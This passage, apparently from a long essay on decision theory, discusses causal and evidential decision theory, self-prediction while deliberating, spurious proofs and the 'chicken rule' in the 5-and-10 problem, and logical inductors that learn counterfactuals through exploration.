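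Kment's theory sometimes differs from EDT on the bet on the laws. In one of his examples, an agent gives 60% to L being true and determining that it denies L, 10% to L being true and determining that it affirms L, and 30% to L being false and leaving both acts possible. So the agent is 70% confident in L, and by stipulation its choice is no evidence about L. To evaluate affirming L, the agent rules out the first possibility, and the probability that L is true becomes 10/40, or 1/4. To evaluate denying L, it rules out the second, and the probability that L is false becomes 30/90, or 1/3. The agent should therefore deny L, even though it thinks L is probably true. Kment finds this verdict plausible on reflection, but it conflicts with Bet, which seemed obvious.

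### Other ways to amend the causal theory

Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, also let Suzie ignore some outcomes. This is Timothy Luke Williamson, not the Williamson whose work on impossible suppositions was discussed earlier. On Kment's account of their theory, the agent ignores an outcome if it is certain that the act could lead to that outcome only by breaking the actual laws. This gives the right answer in the bet on the past but not in the bet on the laws.

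Kment argues that the theory also fails when the first bet includes a coin toss. Yesterday, someone tossed a coin with a 60% chance of tails. Suzie wins $1 by raising her hand if P is true or the coin landed heads, and wins $1 by lowering it if P is true and the coin landed tails. Whichever she does, the laws allow her to win or lose, so the theory excludes no outcome. With p as the probability of P, raising is worth 0.6p + 0.4 and lowering 0.6p, so the theory recommends raising. But P is false if she raises her hand and true if she lowers it, so she has a 40% chance of winning if she raises it and a 60% chance if she lowers it.

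For the bet on the laws, Williamson and Sandgren's *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* offers two repairs. One adds impossible worlds to Lewis's account, so that the laws can hold even where the agent does what they rule out. The other changes how the description of the bet refers to the facts at issue. Gallow's *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking* (2022) develops an account of counterfactuals on which, if the agent had chosen differently, no law would have been broken and the universe's initial conditions would have been the same.

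In *Causal decision theory, context, and determinism*, McNamara (2024) instead blames the classic version of CDT for neglecting how the meaning of a counterfactual depends on context. On a view like this, an agent could hold the laws fixed in one problem and the past in another. Elga had thought such a theory worth exploring, but he saw no obvious general rule for what to hold fixed, especially in a decision that combines both bets.

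### Does the argument apply to programs?

An agent that knows its own program must make a similar choice about what to vary when considering how it might have acted differently. Its program text and inputs correspond to the past, and logic corresponds to the laws. Dorr's approach, which lets the past vary, is analogous to Taylor's suggestion that if the agent had acted differently, its source code would have been different.

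The other option, supposing that the laws are violated, has no good counterpart for a program. Lewis could suppose a small violation because a world with slightly different laws is logically possible. Keeping the program's text while changing its output requires a counterlogical, which supposes something logically impossible. It also allows a bet like Ahmed's second one. If the agent will affirm that arithmetic is true, and supposing that it denies this means supposing that arithmetic fails, then it must count the denial as correct.

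The bet on the past carries over easily to programs. Let P be the proposition that the agent's program returns "lower", and keep Suzie's payoffs. A CDT agent that intervenes on its physical act holds P fixed, so it expects $9 more from raising its hand than from lowering it. It raises its hand and loses $1. An FDT agent intervenes on the program's output, so P changes with the act. It lowers its hand and wins $1. This version doesn't require believing that the universe is deterministic. *Can you control the past?*, a blog essay, similarly uses a Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical deterministic programs with identical inputs. Neither program causally affects the other, but they always make the same choice.

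The support for EDT carries over less well to programs. Suzie cannot work out from the state of the world in 10 million BC whether she will lower her hand, so both acts have a positive probability for her and she can condition on either. But a program can read its own text, which may be only a few lines long. If it deduces that it will raise its hand, the evidential expectation of lowering it is undefined, as in the 5-and-10 problem. Kment's rule fails at the same point. For an agent that knows it is a deterministic program, the rule reduces to EDT and requires the agent to assume that the untaken act is compatible with facts the agent has just used to rule it out.

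## Should an agent be kept from knowing its choice in advance?

A program that reads its own source code can deduce what it will do, and it then can't condition on doing anything else. One response is that an agent shouldn't know its choice while it is still choosing. Since the 1970s, some philosophers have argued that a deliberating person has no probabilities for her own options, or at least has no use for them. In 2011, contributors to LessWrong added a rule to the agent's program that stops it from proving that it won't take an action.

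### Betting on one's own choice

In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, Rabinowicz (2002) distinguishes two versions of the philosophers' thesis. On the weak version, someone who is choosing gives none of her options a probability of 0 or 1. On the strong version, which Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi defend, she gives them no probabilities at all. The weak version would be enough to keep an EDT agent from dividing by zero.

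Spohn and Levi start from the idea that a person's probability for an event is the rate at which she would bet on it. If she would pay up to $40 for a ticket worth $100 if it rains, her probability of rain is 40%.

Spohn argued that bets on one's own acts don't work this way. Suppose someone offers the agent in the 5-and-10 problem a ticket that costs $12 and pays $18 if the agent takes the $5. The agent can buy the ticket, take the $5 and finish with $11, which is better than taking the $10. Now suppose the ticket costs $4 and pays $6. The odds are the same, but the agent would finish with only $7, so it declines. Its willingness to bet depends on the net gain, not the odds, so it has no betting rate and, on this view, no probability for taking the $5. Rabinowicz objects that the argument assumes the agent is certain it would take the $5 after buying the first ticket. That amounts to being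 certain it will act rationally, which the weak thesis rules out.

Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, offers the agent a bet on the better option instead. A ticket pays $1 if the agent takes the $10. The agent controls both choices, so it can pay any price up to $1 for the ticket and then take the $10 without losing money on the bet. Its betting rate is therefore 100%, which makes it certain that it will take the $10. Levi also holds that an option isn't open to an agent who is certain of not taking it. The $5 then stops being an option, as does every inferior option in every decision, so principles of rational choice would never have anything to rule out. Levi finds that unacceptable and concludes that a deliberating agent shouldn't give its options probabilities that also fix its bets.

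Rabinowicz replies that being willing to buy the ticket *and* take the $10 isn't the same as being willing to buy the ticket. A motorist stuck behind a slow lorry may be happy to swerve and accelerate, but he won't want to accelerate if he has any doubt that he will swerve. Levi answers that an agent who really has the combined option can be sure of carrying it out. If the agent has to evaluate the bet separately, they are predicting which bill they will take and are no longer deliberating about it.

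This seems a fair answer to Rabinowicz, but Levi defends a weaker claim than the thesis first suggests. He grants that someone could coherently have probabilities for her options while she deliberates, and argues only that they would be useless to her. James Joyce objects that Levi's argument relies on a flawed account of how to measure belief, and the objection has some force. Betting on her own act gives an agent a new reason to perform it, which makes the bet a poor way to measure her belief, but she may still have a belief to measure.

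Rabinowicz also notes that a repaired version of Spohn's argument, in which the offer of a bet changes the probability of the act, would apply to future acts too. People could then never predict what they will do next week, a conclusion few defenders of the thesis want to accept.

### Does deliberation leave a gap in a person's beliefs?

Alan Hájek rejects the thesis in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), partly because gaps in a person's probabilities would undermine the ratio formula for conditional probability, the usual account of learning, and decision theory. Liu and Price discuss several of his examples in *Heart of DARCness* (2019). In one, he is choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and believes his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he can't have a probability for going to Iraq, he can't have one for her worrying either. In another, someone works out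 from detailed evidence what an unidentified person will probably choose, then discovers that she is that person. It would be odd if her estimate vanished then, especially since she knows more about her own inclinations than an onlooker does.

Liu and Price reply that such gaps are ordinary. A detective who was 75% sure that the butler did it has no settled degree of confidence while she thinks over new evidence. They also give a deeper reason, from the philosopher Richard Moran. If the owner of a guest house asks whether you will have toast this morning, you answer by deciding whether to have it, not by predicting from past breakfasts. While you are deciding, the question "will I?" becomes "shall I?", and deciding gives you knowledge of what you will do that doesn't come from a forecast.

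Liu and Price think that, on this reading, Joyce and Levi hardly disagree. Joyce lets an agent's beliefs about its act change while it deliberates, but he thinks it is always a fallacy to reason "I am likely to do this, so I should". An agent that takes the $5 because it is certain that it will doesn't commit this fallacy openly, since its certainty affects the choice indirectly, by leaving it without a sensible estimate of the value of taking the $10.

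There is a good practical reason not to defer to forecasts about oneself. In *Deliberation and prediction*, Vavova compares two people who each have a 30% chance of running a marathon. One needs to win a place in a lottery, and the other has kept only 30% of her past exercise resolutions. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on both, but the second person makes a mistake if she treats her training as a lottery, because whether she trains is up to her. Vavova still allows her to take the 30% into account, since it may be a reason to find a training partner. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) argues similarly that we are entitled by default to rely on our own agency. Until something shows us wrong, we can go straight from our reasons for an act to the view that we will perform it.

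These arguments are plausible for people, who can rarely deduce their own choices. They don't help a program that deduces its choice before comparing the bills. Ignoring that proof may be justified, but the program still needs a value for taking the $10, and proof-searching agents can get one only from proofs.

### Can EDT do without probabilities for acts?

According to Levi, the thesis undermines Richard Jeffrey's classic version of EDT, which gives every proposition a probability, including propositions about the agent's own acts. Rabinowicz thinks the thesis undermines it only slightly, since EDT uses only the probabilities of consequences given acts, and an agent could have those without having probabilities for the acts.

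The separation is delicate, though, because conditional probabilities in both directions fix the unconditional ones. Take an agent facing Newcomb's problem that is 99% sure the prediction matches its choice, whichever choice it makes. Suppose that it is also 99% sure its choice will match the prediction, whichever prediction the predictor made. Let a be the probability that it takes one box and b the probability that the predictor expected this. Then

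a = 0.99b + 0.01(1 − b)
b = 0.99a + 0.01(1 − a),

and the only solution is a = b = 0.5. The agent has committed itself to a probability for its own act without ever considering the question. Levi argues that any statement of Newcomb's problem that makes EDT and CDT disagree brings in such probabilities, so it isn't a proper decision problem. But EDT needs only the first of the two 99% figures, and an agent can have that one without the other.

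This kind of ignorance isn't enough to make EDT choose well. The agent at the fork in the road satisfied the weak thesis, since it gave going right a small positive probability. It still went left, because its act was correlated with damage that had already happened. Another proposal about deliberation addresses this correlation directly.

### Acts without a past

Huw Price's *Agency and probabilistic causality* (1991) defends EDT against misleading correlations by appealing to the agent's own point of view. Price argues that someone who regards an act as her free choice can't also regard it as a symptom of something already in place. For her, the act begins with her decision. So while she deliberates, she should treat the act as evidentially independent of the past, meaning that supposing she performs it shouldn't change her probabilities for earlier events.

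With this requirement, EDT would give the same answers as CDT in the earlier cases. At the fork, an EDT agent would think damage equally likely on either road, so it would go right. In Newcomb's problem, it would think the opaque box equally likely to be full whichever act it considered, so it would take both boxes. It would also raise its hand in Ahmed's bet on the ancient past and lose $1. The requirement would prevent EDT's embarrassing choices, but EDT would also lose its advantage in the cases where it does better than CDT.

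Schwarz, in *A dutch book against CDT?*, describes what Ahmed considers the best argument for independence. On this argument, while someone deliberates, asking what she will do is the same as asking what she should do. A gambling addict knows that she has often given in to temptation, but that is no reason to gamble, so it has no bearing on what she should do, and therefore none on what she will do. Ahmed replies that "I will gamble" can express either a prediction or an intention, and only the intention should be unaffected by her record. Schwarz adds that the two questions become the same only at the end of deliberation, and only for someone who believes she is rational. Someone who doubts this may well expect to do one thing while thinking she should do another.

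These replies seem right. The addict's record is still relevant to whether she will gamble, even though it isn't a reason to gamble. *Egan and Agents* proposes a more limited repair, in which the agent replaces the conditional probabilities with fictional ones that are equal for every act, but only after finding that conditioning would mislead it about something causally independent of its act. This is more plausible as advice, but it relies on a causal judgement that Price hoped to avoid.

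Price had earlier tried to reconcile EDT with taking both boxes, but his view later changed. In *"Click!" Bait for Causalists*, Price and Liu (2018) discuss an example from the philosopher Michael Dummett. A man finds that whenever he says "Click!" before opening an envelope, it doesn't contain a bill. Dummett thought that if this held for months and nothing else explained it, it would be rational to keep saying "Click!", even though someone had posted the envelope the day before. Price and Liu argue that we might then reasonably describe the word as *causing* the absence of a bill, in which case CDT would also recommend saying it.

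They suggest asking whether people who follow the evidential advice end up better off. The advice fails in the smoking gene example, because people who give up smoking to lower their probability of cancer carry the gene as often as they would have if they had smoked. It succeeds in Newcomb's problem, where one-boxers get rich. By the same test, the agent at the fork should go right, because healthy agents that stay on the left to avoid bad news have had no fewer cosmic-ray strikes than anyone else and earn 5 less.

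The test requires someone to judge how agents of each kind would fare, and the 5-and-10 problem provides no way to do that. Full independence is no easier to apply there. The agent's output follows from a program that someone wrote before the agent ran, so treating the act as independent of the past means treating it as independent of that program. The agent would have to cut the link between program and action by stipulation, as CDT does, and would again have to know where to cut it.

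### The chicken rule

Whether an agent can predict itself also depends on what it does with the prediction. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) compares the philosophers' debate with the halting problem, Alan Turing's proof that no program can determine for every program whether it will ever stop. If such a program existed, one could write a second program that used the first to predict whether the second would stop, and then did the opposite. An agent therefore can't both predict itself perfectly and be able to defy its predictions. A programmer who wants an agent that can't predict itself can write one that defies its own predictions.

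Vladimir Nesov's rule does this, and Vladimir Slepnev described it in a 2011 post. To avoid questions about running time, the agent gets an oracle that can tell whether PA proves a given sentence. Before it compares any payoffs, it runs through its actions:

```
for each action a, starting with the $10:
    if PA proves "A() ≠ a", return a
otherwise, compare the actions by proof as before
```

Forum members call this "playing chicken with the universe", after the game in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. The agent threatens to make arithmetic false by taking any action that arithmetic proves it won't take.

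If PA proves only true sentences, the agent never has to carry out the threat. If PA proved that the agent won't take the $10, the agent would take it, and PA would have proved a falsehood. The same is true of the $5, so PA proves neither sentence and the agent always goes on to the comparison.

The rule stops the spurious proof at a definite step. The sentence P in that proof was "if A returns 5, U returns 5, and if A returns 10, U returns 0". The proof needed PA to verify that if P is provable, A returns 5, which makes P true. With the rule in place, the reasoning goes differently:

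1. Suppose P is provable. Then PA proves that if A returns 10, U returns 0.
2. PA also proves, from the code of U, that if A returns 10, U returns 10.
3. Together these prove that A doesn't return 10.
4. The rule therefore makes A return 10, and U pays 10.
5. The second half of P is now false.

So if P is provable, it is false. Löb's theorem needs the opposite implication, so it no longer yields a proof of P.

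If the agent has an oracle, a spurious proof can't get round the rule by using some other fact tied to the choice. Suppose the program displays the number it is about to choose, and PA can prove that it displays only a 5. PA can also prove that if the program takes the $10, it displays a 10. Assuming that it takes the $10 then leads to a contradiction, from which anything follows. But the same two facts prove that it won't take the $10, so an agent with an oracle would take the $10 at once and display a 10. Since PA proves only truths, it can't have proved that the display shows only a 5. An agent that looked only for short or direct refutations could miss this refutation.

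The rule doesn't require an oracle. An agent can search in order of length for proofs of each action's payoff and proofs that it won't take the action. If it proves that it won't take an action before it proves the action's payoff, or at the same length, it takes that action. If the shortest proof of the payoff has n steps, then PA, if consistent, can't prove in n steps or fewer that the agent won't take the action. A spurious proof of a payoff that starts by proving the agent won't take the action is therefore longer than the straightforward proof.

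### When the order of search decides the choice

*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) studies an agent without a separate chicken rule. In the original spurious argument, the agent has to get from "a proof exists" to "I will find that proof before any rival proof", so it needs to know its search order. Benson-Tilsen's model gives the agent this knowledge.

The agent has a list of possible utilities for each action. For each action a, it goes down the list, asks the oracle whether PA proves "if I take a, utility is y", and stores the first y that gets a yes. It then takes the action with the highest stored utility, breaking ties in favor of the action that comes later in its numbering. The actual utility depends only on the agent's action, and PA can prove the utility of each action.

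For each action, the agent stores either the true utility or the first figure it tries. The true figure always gets a yes. If a false figure also gets a yes, PA has proved two incompatible claims about the result of taking the action, and therefore that the agent won't take it. Every figure then gets a yes, so the agent stores the first one it tries.

Suppose that in the 5-and-10 problem, the first figure on the list is 1 for the $5 and 0 for the $10.

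1. Suppose PA proves that the agent won't take the $10. The agent then stores 0 for the $10.
2. For the $5, it stores either the true figure, 5, or the first on the list, 1.
3. Both are above 0, so it takes the $5, and it is true that it doesn't take the $10.
4. PA can verify steps 1 to 3, so by Löb's theorem it proves that the agent won't take the $10.
5. The agent stores 0 for the $10 and 5 for the $5, and takes the $5.

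Now suppose that both lists start with infinity. If PA proved that the agent won't take the $10, the agent would store infinity for the $10. It would then take some action for which it had stored infinity, and PA would have proved that this action pays an infinite amount, which is false. So PA doesn't prove that the agent won't take the $10, and the same argument applies to the $5. The agent therefore stores 5 for the $5 and 10 for the $10, and takes the $10.

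| First figure tried for the $5 | First figure tried for the $10 | Figures the agent stores | Its choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 and 0 | $5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 and 10 | $10 |
| Infinity | 0 | 5 and 0 | $5 |
| Infinity | Infinity | 5 and 10 | $10 |

In the second row, the agent is right by luck. It wrongly values the $5 at 0, which does no harm because the $5 is the worse bill. In the third row, starting only one list with infinity doesn't help.

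Starting with infinity has the same effect as the chicken rule, because any action that PA refuted would appear to pay infinity, so the agent would take it. If the agent knows the highest possible payoff, it can start with that instead. Benson-Tilsen proves that, given only the actions and the possible outcomes, no other search order guarantees the best result. Suppose that payoffs can go up to 100, but the agent tries 7 first for both actions and chooses the second in a tie. The first action pays 100 and the second pays 8. If PA refuted the first, the agent would store 7 for it and either 7 or 8 for the second, so it would take the second. By Löb's theorem again, it does take the second, and gets 8 instead of 100. One can construct a similar universe whenever the lowest starting payoff is below some possible payoff.

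The slogan that playing chicken is the only way to win overstates the result, which covers only agents that have an oracle, know their own search order and compare actions by proving conditionals about themselves. Benson-Tilsen remarks that in such a universe, an agent could simply ask what each possible policy would earn and get the right answer. That resembles the 2021 proposal to run altered copies of the agent. He keeps the riskier proof-based method because he wants to understand agents that can recognise other copies of themselves by deduction.

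### Modal UDT

Later versions of the proof-searching agent drop the explicit chicken rule. One of them, modal UDT, is written in provability logic, which studies what one can prove about provability itself, written □. The agent goes through the outcomes from best to worst and, for each outcome, tries each action in turn. It takes the first action it can prove leads to the outcome. If it finds no such proof for any outcome, it takes a default action.

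In the 5-and-10 problem, the agent first checks whether PA proves that taking the $5 leads to getting $10. PA could prove this only by proving that the agent doesn't take the $5. The agent would then take the $5 and make that conclusion false, so PA has no such proof. The agent next checks whether PA proves that taking the $10 leads to getting $10, finds the proof and takes the $10. If PA proved that the agent wouldn't take some action, it would also prove that the action leads to the best outcome. The agent checks that outcome first, so it doesn't need an explicit rule for taking such an action.

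Benja Fallenstein found a problem in which modal UDT still does worse than it could. In one version, a safe bill always pays $5, and a risky bill pays $10 unless PA proves that the agent won't take it, in which case it pays nothing. Any agent that takes the risky bill gets $10, because PA can't have proved that it won't. Even an agent that takes the risky bill without any reasoning therefore gets $10, while modal UDT takes the safe bill and gets $5.

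Let R be "the agent takes the risky bill".

1. Suppose PA proves R → □¬R. Taking the risky bill pays nothing when □¬R holds, so PA also proves that if R, the payoff is 0.
2. PA proves that the safe bill pays $5. The agent's search stops there at the latest, so it takes the risky bill only if it has already found a proof that R leads to $10 or to $5.
3. Either of those, combined with the proof that R leads to 0, proves ¬R. So if R holds, □¬R holds.
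4. PA can verify all this, so it proves □(R → □¬R) → (R → □¬R). By Löb's theorem, it proves R → □¬R.
5. The agent therefore has a proof that the risky bill pays nothing. If it took that bill anyway, PA would have proved a false sentence, namely that it won't. So it takes the safe bill.

The agent judges the risky bill by the only circumstances in which, as far as can be shown in PA, the agent would take it. In these imaginary situations, PA proves that the agent won't take the bill, and the agent takes it because it is playing chicken. The agent at the fork made a similar mistake when it judged the right-hand road by what happens to damaged agents. In both cases, the agent would take the better action only if something abnormal happened, and it counts the abnormality against the action.

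The problem is contrived, since the payoff depends on what PA proves about the agent. It doesn't contradict Benson-Tilsen's result, because he assumes that PA can prove what each action pays, and here PA can't prove that the risky bill pays $10. An agent with a stronger proof system might escape this case, though one could write an analogous case for that system. Fallenstein grants that any agent does badly in some problem designed to punish it. This one is troubling because nothing warns the agent, which finds exactly one provable payoff for each bill, as it would in a problem it handled perfectly.

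### What the ignorance costs

Benson-Tilsen calls the chicken rule unappealing because the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge. But the rule only keeps the agent from proving in PA that it will take the $10. An onlooker who assumes that PA proves only truths can work this out. The rule therefore creates the same difference between an agent and its observers that Levi describes in people, as do Liu and Price.

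However, the agent's ignorance extends further than Levi wanted, to its future choices. If PA proved today that the agent won't take the $5 tomorrow, tomorrow's agent would find the same proof and take the $5. So PA can't prove this today either, and an agent that plans using only PA can't rule out that it will later make an obviously bad choice. Rabinowicz complained that Spohn's repaired argument would also cover future acts. His complaint applies with more force here, because the conclusion actually follows.

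Benson-Tilsen also finds it unclear whether an agent that could rewrite itself would keep the rule. The first row of the table gives a reason for doubt. PA proves that the agent in that row takes the $5 and so gets $5. It can't prove that an agent with the chicken rule gets $10, because that would prove that the agent won't take the $5. An agent that trusted only PA when choosing which of the two to become would therefore be guaranteed $5 from the worse design but not $10 from the better one.

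The rule is hardest to apply to agents that use probabilities. The obvious version makes the agent immediately take any action that has probability zero. Benson-Tilsen warns that in a framework Paul Christiano and colleagues developed for giving probabilities to logical theories, this may only force the action's probability to be infinitesimal, meaning above zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number. The agent can then divide by that probability, but the action's value depends on whatever strange circumstances account for it. A stricter rule could make the agent take each action with some ordinary positive probability, which is random exploration.

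Benson-Tilsen suspects that this self-imposed ignorance may be unavoidable for agents that know every consequence of their beliefs. He therefore hopes for a theory of agents that don't know all these consequences. Such agents would be uncertain about their own output simply because they hadn't finished computing it.

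## Can an agent learn what the action it never takes would bring?

An agent that hasn't finished computing its own output doesn't need the chicken rule to be unsure of what it will do. It can also learn from experience, which the proof-searching agents couldn't. But even if it faces the 5-and-10 problem every day, its experience covers only the bills it takes, so it may not find out what each bill pays.

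### A market in mathematical sentences

*Logical Induction* (2016), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes an algorithm that gives a probability to every sentence in a mathematical language and refines these probabilities over time. The sentences include claims about computations that the algorithm hasn't had time to run. It works like a stock market in which a share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30%. Meanwhile, a slow mechanical search proves more sentences. According to *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), the goal is to predict what that search will prove or disprove, well before it does.

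Traders are programs that buy and sell shares at the market's prices. The market is a *logical inductor* if no reasonably fast trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. Suppose the prices gave every distant digit of pi a 20% chance of being a 7. About a tenth of the digits seem to be 7s, so a trader could make unlimited profits by selling shares in the sentences that say these digits are 7s. A logical inductor's prices for these sentences therefore have to move towards 10%.

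An agent can use such a market to reason about itself. The sentence "The agent takes the $10 today" has a price like any other, even though the agent's code already determines whether it is true.

To evaluate an action by conditioning on it, the agent needs the prices of *conditional bets*. A conditional bet on B given A is a bet on B that both sides call off if A is false. A trader can make one by buying one share in "A and B" and selling c shares in A. If both sentences are true, the trader gains 1 − c. If A is true and B is false, the trader loses c. If A is false, all the shares are worthless. The two trades together cost nothing when c is P(A and B)/P(A), the conditional probability of B given A. Traders can bet in a similar way on the agent's utility given that it takes the $10, and the price of that contract is the evidential expected utility of taking the $10.

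### A trader that never loses

Scott Garrabrant posed the 5-and-10 problem for an agent of this kind in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, a 2017 forum post. Each day, the agent looks up the two conditional expectations, takes the bill with the higher one and receives its face value. Garrabrant shows that with some logical inductors, the agent keeps taking the $5 rather than learning to take the $10.

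In his construction, one trader starts with most of the money in the market. Suppose it uses that money to hold the estimate for the $5 at 5 and the estimate for the $10 at 0.

1. The rich trader sells contracts on the $10 at any price above 0. Other traders would like to buy them, but they don't have enough money to push the price up much.
2. The agent compares 5 with 0 and takes the $5.
3. The contracts on the $5 pay exactly what they cost, so the rich trader loses nothing on them.
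4. The agent didn't take the $10, so everyone who traded contracts on it gets their money back.
5. The next day, the rich trader has as much money as before and does the same again.

A trader that correctly bets that taking the $10 would pay 10 also gets its money back every day, and never becomes richer. So no trader makes unlimited profits, and the market still counts as a logical inductor. Garrabrant considers this the same problem as spurious proofs.

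The construction assumes that the proof search establishes each day's choice and payoff before the next day's trading, so that the trader gets its money back in time. If the search is slower, the trader can use the same method on days spaced further apart.

Garrabrant's result shows that the definition of a logical inductor permits this behaviour, but doesn't imply that every inductor behaves this way. A commenter on the post asked whether the rich trader was representative of the difficulty. The reply was that an inductor's behaviour is hard to analyse precisely, so people tend to study something like the worst case, and that the problems they find this way probably correspond to real ones.

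The same commenter suggested giving other traders enough money to bet on every action, so that the market always assigned each action at least some small probability. That wouldn't make the rich trader lose money, because it loses only if the agent actually takes the $10 sometimes, not if the market merely expects it to. Benson-Tilsen describes a scheme for training an inductor on counterfactuals that has a similar gap. Its guarantee covers the actions the agent takes, and he says the scheme "probably suffers from spurious counterfactuals".

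### Can proofs correct the price?

Another reply under Garrabrant's post pointed out that this particular case has a solution. Suppose the inductor's prices obey the rules of propositional logic and give probability 1 to every sentence that the search has already proved. The problem's code quickly yields a proof of "if the agent takes the $10, it gets 10", so the sentence "the agent takes the $10 and gets something else" then has probability 0. As long as taking the $10 has positive probability, its conditional expectation is exactly 10 and no amount of money can lower it, so the agent takes the $10.

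This works because the agent can prove what taking the $10 would pay. The commenter acknowledged that Garrabrant's example was only an illustration, and that people want inductors for problems in which the agent lacks the computing power to prove such things. If the payoff of the second bill depended on a calculation that would take a year, the agent would have to generalise from earlier cases. The rich trader could then still set the bill's price if the agent had never taken it.

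### Exploration and what it guarantees

The standard remedy in machine learning is *exploration*. The agent takes each action with a small probability ε, whatever its estimated value, so it gathers data on all of them. Garrabrant compares exploration to the chicken rule, which also stops the agent from being sure that it won't take an action.

If ε is 1%, the agent takes the $10 on about one day in a hundred even while the rich trader holds its price near 0. On those days, the trader must pay out 10 on contracts it sold for almost nothing. It eventually runs out of money, while the traders that valued the $10 correctly grow rich and push the price up. Garrabrant states that the agent then converges to taking the $10 on all but a fraction ε of days.

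The exploration has to be unpredictable. If the rich trader could predict which days the agent would explore, it could price the $10 accurately on those days and keep the price too low on all the others. The agent therefore explores pseudorandomly, using a calculation whose results look random to the traders.

One drawback is that some actions are too dangerous to try even once. Demski points out in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* that an agent forced to explore would eventually press a button that destroyed the world. He would rather have the agent experiment only when it expects the information to be worth more than what it gives up. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 10% chance that the unfamiliar bill pays 10 every day and a 90% chance that it never pays anything. Trying it once brings an expected 1 instead of a certain 5, a loss of 4. But there is a 10% chance that the agent learns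 how to earn 5 more on every later day. That is an average gain of 0.5 a day, which makes up for the loss after eight days.

Demski hopes to prove that such an agent explores everything except what it considers too risky. This guarantee would be weaker than the one forced exploration gives, because it depends on the agent's starting beliefs. An agent has no reason to try taking the $10 if it is certain that doing so pays nothing, or if it fears that doing so would cause a disaster.

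### When nobody can foresee the experiment

Exploration also changes what the agent learns. The agent can now take an action either because it looks best or because the exploration rule selects it, and the consequences may depend on the reason. In particular, other people may be able to predict choices made for the first reason but not the second.

Garrabrant shows this with a second payoff. The agent gets a little more for taking the 10, but a much larger reward for being predicted to take the 5. The predictor is the same inductor the agent uses, so it has no information that the agent lacks. In a numerical version, the agent receives the face value of the bill it takes plus 100 times the probability that the inductor assigned to its taking the 5. With exploration at 1%, the payoffs are as follows.

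| | Agent usually takes the 5 | Agent usually takes the 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Inductor's probability for the 5 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Payoff on days when it takes the 5 | 5 + 99 = 104 | 5 + 1 = 6 |
| Payoff on days when it takes the 10 | 10 + 99 = 109 | 10 + 1 = 11 |

An agent that usually takes the 5 does very well. But on the rare days when it explores, it takes the 10 and gets 5 more, because the inductor could not predict that it would explore that day. The expected payoff conditional on taking the 10 is therefore higher, and the agent switches. Once it usually takes the 10, it gets 5 less when it explores by taking the 5, so it never switches back. It ends up with 11 on most days, though it could have had 104.

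This is essentially Newcomb's problem, and an agent that chooses by evidential expectations has ended up choosing as CDT recommends. That isn't surprising, because randomising breaks the correlation between an action and everything that isn't an effect of it. Scientists randomise their experiments for this reason, and a learner that experiments at random likewise learns what its actions cause. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues prove a related result for a common type of learning algorithm, which can settle on a policy only if the policy is ratifiable, meaning that every action the policy chooses is optimal given that policy. Always taking the 5 fails this condition because, once the inductor predicts that the agent will take the 5, taking the 10 pays more.

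Garrabrant expects the same problem in a Prisoner's Dilemma between an agent of this kind and an opponent of similar power that tries to imitate it. If the agent starts out cooperating, the opponent can't foresee its random defections and cooperates in those rounds too. Defecting therefore looks better, so the agent learns to defect. The opponent then learns to expect this and defects more often, but nothing in the agent's data links the opponent's behaviour to the agent's own choice.

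A museum with night guards could make this mistake. Suppose the guards cost $200 a night. Burglars stay away because they know the guards are there, but the guards couldn't stop a burglar who had already broken in. To test whether it needs them, the museum sends them home on a few nights chosen at random. Burglars don't know which nights, so nothing happens and the museum saves $200 each time. It concludes that the guards are useless and dismisses them. Burglars soon notice, and the museum loses an average of $1,000 a night. If it now hires guards for a few random nights, it still loses an average of $1,000 on each and pays the $200 as well, so its data still count against hiring them. Sending the guards home at random correctly measured the effect of their unexpected absence, but the museum needed to know what would happen if they were regularly absent.

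A much more powerful predictor could foresee the agent's experiments. In Garrabrant's problem, taking the 5 as an experiment would then bring the large reward and taking the 10 as an experiment would forfeit it, so the agent could learn the connection. His second obstacle remains even with such a predictor.

Each day, the agent knows a random bit that the predictor doesn't know. When the bit is 1, the agent gets a large reward if the predictor expects that it would have taken the 5 had the bit been 0. When the bit is 0, the prediction has no effect, so the agent takes the 10. When the bit is 1, the agent can no longer affect what it would have done had the bit been 0, so it also takes the 10. If the reward is 100, this agent averages 10 a day. Taking the 5 when the bit is 0 and the 10 when it is 1 would average 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 110 = 57.5.

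An agent that didn't yet know the bit would want to commit to the better rule. Garrabrant compares the case to poker, where players often gain by acting the same way whether or not they have something to hide. An updateless agent would choose a rule for both values of the bit using the probabilities it had before learning the bit. A logical inductor can't easily do this, because its beliefs don't come from updating an original set of probabilities that it could return to.

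### Two hypotheses about Newcomb's problem

The agents so far learned from conditional bets. Permissive CDT instead bets on counterfactuals, which it treats as basic sentences with their own prices. Its one stated axiom makes these counterfactuals match the facts only for the action the agent actually takes. Demski argues that this makes some mistakes impossible to correct, even when the agent takes both actions fairly often.

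His example is a repeated Newcomb's problem. The first box always contains $1. The second contains $10 if a perfect predictor expects the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Let p be the probability that the agent takes only the second box. Some traders in the agent's inductor bet on the *physical hypothesis* that the second box's contents don't depend on the agent's choice, and others bet on the *logical hypothesis* that the prediction always matches the choice.

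| | Value of taking one box | Value of taking both |
|---|---|---|
| Physical hypothesis | 10p | 1 + 10p |
| Logical hypothesis | 10 | 1 |

If most of the money is behind the physical hypothesis, the agent normally takes both boxes. When the traders can foresee this, p is close to 0, and both hypotheses imply that taking both boxes pays 1. The hypotheses differ only in what they imply about taking one box, which the agent doesn't do, so it doesn't learn which hypothesis is right.

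An agent that values information may sometimes be nearly indifferent between the two choices, in which case p might be 0.5. Under the physical hypothesis, taking one box is then worth 5 and taking both is worth 6. The agent actually gets 10 if it takes one box and 1 if it takes both. The logical hypothesis gives the correct payoff for whichever choice the agent makes, so its supporters should make money.

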